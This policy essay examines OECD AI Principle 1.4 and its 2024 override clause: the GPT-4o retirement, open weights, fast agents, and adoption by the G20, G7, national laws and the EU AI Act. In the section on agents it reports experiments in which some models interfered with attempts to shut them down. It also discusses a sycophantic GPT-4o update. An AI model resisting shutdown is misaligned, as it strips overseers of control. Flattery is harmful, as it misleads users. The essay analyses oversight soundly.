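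GPT-4o is still not fully decommissioned. Developers who build their own products on it can use it until 14 January 2027. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave them three months' notice and named a replacement, though its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The policy allows three months for specialised variants, and OpenAI may have put GPT-4o in that category. One user on OpenAI's developer forum objected to a shutdown "without required notice".

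### Where the clause is hardest to apply

Open release is the most obvious difficulty. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can issue a corrected version but can't make people install it, and deleting the original from its own website doesn't affect other copies. Each operator can still switch off its own copy, so the override clause works for individual installations, but nobody can decommission the model as a whole.

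The OECD acknowledges that licence terms may be hard to enforce for fully downloadable systems, and it suggests releasing models gradually as evidence about their risks emerges. The developer's main decision therefore comes before publication. However, open weights also protect users if a developer retires a model carelessly. A hospital with its own copy can return to last year's version without needing permission. In one thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down.

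AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, can be hard to stop in time because they act quickly. An agent that deletes files or sends payments may finish before its supervisor has read the first alert, and an off switch then only prevents further damage. The practical answer is to set limits before the agent starts, such as a spending cap, a delay before any irreversible action, or an automatic cut-off. A human still sets the limits but no longer judges each action. Agents can also affect one another. The OECD warns that two systems that are harmless separately may cause harm together, so stopping one of them may not be enough. In 2025 experiments, Palisade Research found that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a cut-off should be outside the control of the system it is meant to stop.

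Undesired behaviour can also go unnoticed. OpenAI discovered its mistake within days because huge numbers of people were talking to the model and some complained. The triage software's mistakes are harder to notice, because a patient who waits too long may never learn that software ranked her, and the nurse sees only a plausible number. For systems like this, the override clause depends on the records and risk reviews now in Principle 1.5.

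People who can all see a system's behaviour may still disagree about whether it is undesired. Many users valued GPT-4o's warmth. VentureBeat reported that one critic, Terre, considered the model fundamentally unsafe and saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem, because the model catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. This argument calls for caution because it is hard to refute: it treats every objection from users as another reason to ignore them. But the opposite rule, that behaviour is fine if users like it, would have kept the sycophantic update in service.

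A published specification helps somewhat. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so outsiders could judge the update against a standard that existed before the dispute. But OpenAI still wrote that standard and decided when to act on it.

The usual reply to these objections is that a principle sets an aim and leaves the means to technical standards and law. The Recommendation takes this approach, and its 2024 version says governments should adopt "outcome-based approaches that provide flexibility". The reply is convincing for fast agents and unnoticed faults, because engineers can develop better cut-offs and tests, and a requirement that a human approve every action would have become outdated. It is less convincing for open weights, because a standard introduced after the weights are published can't recall the copies. Engineers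 also can't settle whose judgement of "undesired" should prevail. That is a question of authority, and a company that disagrees with the answer has to comply only if the law requires it.

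## How far have the G20 and national governments adopted its language?

The 2019 version of Principle 1.4 spread quickly. The G20 copied it within three weeks, and in 2023 the G7 reused several of its phrases and the United Kingdom paraphrased it. The 2024 version has had much less visible influence. The G20 has not adopted it, and several governments had written rules for stopping AI systems before the OECD added the override clause.

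Identical long phrases are the best evidence of influence, because two groups of drafters rarely choose the same one by chance. An explicit citation shows that officials knew of the principle, though the principle may not have changed what they did. A shared idea is weak evidence, since almost every government wants AI to be safe and some had said so before 2019.

### The G20 and the 2019 text

G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. In their statement, they committed to an approach guided by non-binding principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI", and the annex reproduces all three clauses of Principle 1.4 word for word (G20, 2019). This is the clearest case of influence, because the ministers both cited the OECD text and copied it.

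The G20 "supports" the Recommendation's five principles for AI actors but only "takes note of" its recommendations to governments. The annex omits the OECD's definitions, so it gives duties to "AI actors" across the "AI system lifecycle" without explaining either term. The OECD's *Examples of AI* (2020), a background report for the G20, covered such key terms the next year. The annex also leaves out the OECD's instruction to report on implementation, so nobody has to check whether G20 members follow the principles.

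Through the annex, six governments that had not signed the Recommendation supported the wording of 1.4: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Saudi Arabia has since become an Adherent, one of 49 by April 2026 according to *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case. Getting China and Russia to support a text that the OECD wrote was a diplomatic achievement, but supporting a non-binding text commits a government to very little.

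Under the Saudi presidency in July 2020, the G20 (2020) digital ministers went slightly further. They supported both halves of the text, and each promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". They also published examples of national policies. Those listed under robustness, security and safety were either guidelines for governments and organisations or research into practical tools. Countries had chosen their own examples, and few of the policies were old enough to be evaluated.

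The leaders' declaration from New Delhi in September 2023 reaffirmed the AI principles and gave their date as 2019. The Rio de Janeiro summit of November 2024 was the first after the OECD's revision, but the leaders did not issue a new annex. Brazil's presidency had made information integrity, which the new clause (c) also addresses, a priority for digital ministers that year, but pursued it separately from the AI principles.

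At the November 2025 Johannesburg summit, which the United States boycotted, the G20 (2025) leaders again reaffirmed "the G20 AI principles" without mentioning the OECD's changes. Their call for "appropriate human oversight" repeats a phrase from the New Delhi declaration, which was issued eight months before the OECD adopted the override clause, so it is not evidence that the clause influenced the G20.

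The G20 still refers to the 2019 text, so "Principle 1.4(b)" in a G20 document means traceability. This is probably due more to inertia than to disagreement. The G20 has no permanent secretariat to propose an update, and changing the annex would need the consent of members that had no say in the OECD's revision.

The American G20 presidency of 2026 has had other priorities. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The next day, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on a joint statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). According to the local news report *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026), it covers AI, research, intellectual property,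 workforce development and supply chains. *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (IANS, 2026) described the result as a new set of principles for speeding up innovation, investment and growth.

A statement with those aims is unlikely to include a duty to build shutdown mechanisms. The leaders could still take up the 2024 changes at their Miami summit, which Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

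### The G7's Hiroshima principles

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. They came out of the "Hiroshima process", which Japan had started that May, and they explicitly build on the OECD's principles. The first one closely follows the 2019 version of 1.4:

| Subject | Principle 1.4, 2019 version | First Hiroshima principle, 2023 |
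|---|---|---|
| Duration | Systems should be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" | The same four words |
| Acceptable risk | No "unreasonable safety risk" | No "unreasonable risks" |
| Traceability | AI actors "should ensure" it | Developers "should seek to enable" it |
| What to record | Datasets, processes and decisions during the lifecycle | Datasets, processes and decisions during development |

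The phrases come in the same order, so the drafters almost certainly worked from the OECD text. They broadened it by dropping "safety" before "risks", but weakened it by requiring a developer only to try to make a system traceable, and only for the period of development. In the triage example, this requirement would cover the source of the training data but not the log showing that no nurse changed the patient's score.

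The OECD may also have taken some wording from the G7. In the seventh Hiroshima principle, the G7 asked for ways to identify AI-generated content "where technically feasible", and the OECD put the same qualifier into its information-integrity clause six months later. Lawyers use this phrase often, so the match proves little by itself, but every G7 government is also an Adherent and took part in both discussions. The override clause has no such source in the Hiroshima text, where the G7 asked developers to act on problems after deployment but not to make sure that someone could shut a system down.

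### National policies

The OECD's 2024 Report names many national policies that draw on the OECD principles or put them into practice. The strength of the evidence varies widely.

| Policy | Evidence of a link | What it shares with Principle 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| UK white paper on AI regulation, 2023 | Close paraphrase and citation | Systems that are "robust, secure and safe" through the lifecycle, with continual risk management |
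| Israel's draft white paper, 2022 | Citation, by the OECD's account | Non-binding principles for developing, using and regulating AI |
| Korea's AI ethics guidelines, 2020 | Citation, by the OECD's account | Safety throughout development and use |
| Japan's draft AI guidelines for business | Citation, by the OECD's account | General safety aims |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, 2019 | Shared idea | An impact assessment before a federal system is launched |
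| Self-driving laws in six countries | Shared idea | Limits on physical danger |

Britain's safety principle is the closest national copy of the OECD's wording, combining clauses (a) and (c) of the 2019 version in a single sentence. But it is no more binding than the original, because the government left existing regulators to apply it without new legal duties. White & Case warn that different regulators may interpret it differently.

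Two of the OECD's examples under 1.4 predate the Recommendation, so they cannot have resulted from it. Canada's directive took effect on 1 April 2019, seven weeks before the Council adopted the principles. President Trump signed the other example, a memorandum that the OECD cited for its aim of making federal data and models traceable, in February 2019. Both countries helped to write the Recommendation, so their national policies may have influenced the OECD.

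This is even more likely for the override clause. In 2017 Japan proposed guidelines for AI research that included a principle of "controllability", with shutdown and repair as possible countermeasures. Under Korea's 2020 guidelines, systems should have functions that let users control them when they make an obvious error. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle. The OECD cited Germany's self-driving rules in the 2024 Report, but did not mention that they already contained something close to the override clause.

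### Did the EU AI Act take anything from 1.4?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, takes part of its definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised definition. Both describe a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The definitions are not identical, but they share too much wording for the overlap to be a coincidence.

The EU AI Act shares little wording with Principle 1.4. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for patient triage in emergency care. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, providers of these systems must manage risks, enable automatic logs, provide for human oversight and ensure robustness and cybersecurity. The 2019 version of the principle covers the same subjects. The closest phrases are "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the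 Act and "foreseeable use or misuse" in clause (a) of the principle. European product-safety law used that expression long before the OECD wrote about AI, so both texts probably took it from there.

The Act also covers the three actions in the override clause. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely. Under Article 20, a provider whose system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The legislators cannot have taken the idea from the override clause, because the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already included a "stop" button, and the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, before the OECD revised its principles. The Act's preamble refers instead to the 2019 ethics guidelines by the EU's own expert group.

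The Act is clearer than the OECD principle about who must do what. In the hospital example, the developer would have to build the control that stops the software, and the hospital would have to assign competent people to use it. That would largely settle who should have provided an off switch.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those obligations were due to start. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 (on robustness and cybersecurity) and 20, but they let the Commission limit how these articles apply to AI in certain regulated products if other EU law gives equivalent protection. A system that meets the conditions in the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products will also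 count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

In another respect, the amendments go well beyond the OECD's override clause, which only calls for someone to be able to stop a system. They give a public authority, the EU's AI Office, power to require this by withdrawing or recalling certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. The office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders. The provisions on withdrawal and penalties do not refer to the OECD.

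American policy has a similar requirement. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to safely stop using a "high-impact" AI system if they could not adequately reduce its risks. The memorandum is based on American statutes and executive orders, so this too is a shared idea with no documented link to the override clause.

### How national rules differ

Digital Policy Alert's *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) compares 11 AI rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States, and shows that rules under the same principle can vary widely. About 20 percent of the requirements concerned safety.

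The rulebooks contained 744 instances of the project's 74 types of requirement. Only three types appeared in all seven jurisdictions, according to Digital Policy Alert (2024): data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two. Neither of two practical safety requirements, testing a system and being able to stop it, appeared in all seven.

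In *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024) called the implementation of 1.4 a "patchwork". They compared rules on system safety, data security, licensing, prohibition and testing. These subjects only partly match the principle, since neither version of 1.4 mentions licences or bans, and the list omits the ability to override a system, which the 2024 version includes. The rules they compared also differed in legal force. China's were regulations, while the American ones included NIST's voluntary framework and an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

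Rules with the same name can differ too. Several governments require watermarks on AI-generated content, but for different types of content. A company could comply in one country and break the law in another, even though both rules serve the same OECD principle. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) treats this variety partly as an opportunity, because governments can learn from one another's experiments.

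The comparison is useful for finding gaps, but it cannot show that the OECD caused any of these rules. The researchers decided which requirements belonged under which principle, and they used the same method for China, which was not an Adherent, as for Canada.

### What the OECD's "progress" rests on

The OECD concluded in the 2024 Report that "evidence indicates progress" on Principle 1.4. It used the same phrase for all ten of its principles and recommendations, so readers can learn little from it about any one of them.

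Most of the evidence came from the governments themselves. Twice a year, the OECD invites national contact points to describe their AI policies for its database. By January 2024, the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from Adherents and the EU. The OECD gave totals for some subjects, such as about 400 initiatives on digital ecosystems, but not for Principle 1.4. Even a large total would measure only government activity, not whether hospitals, for example, tested their software more carefully.

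The OECD sent governments a questionnaire in December 2023. Of the 46 Adherents, 17 are represented in its chart of the main opportunities from advanced AI, and only seven in its chart of the main risks. In their written answers, some governments said their main problem was turning broad principles into practical measures. Others wanted benchmarks and better monitoring, and several thought the principles would not be enough without regulation. The OECD has since produced a policy toolkit with practical guidance and examples, which it promotes on its *AI Risk & Accountability* page.

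Some of the OECD's examples of adoption are also now out of date. It cited Canada's proposed AI law under several principles, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. Mexico has abolished the data protection institute whose AI guidance the OECD cited under accountability. Korea's AI law, however, took effect in January 2026. It requires human oversight for high-impact systems and risk management across the lifecycle for the most computationally demanding ones. Because companies have to comply, the law is firmer evidence of progress than most of what the OECD had in 2024.

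White & Case conclude that the principles of bodies such as the OECD, the UN and the G7 should encourage consistency, but that "in practice this does not seem to have worked". That is a fair judgement on consistency, but Principle 1.4 is flexible enough that two countries could both take it seriously and still pass very different laws.
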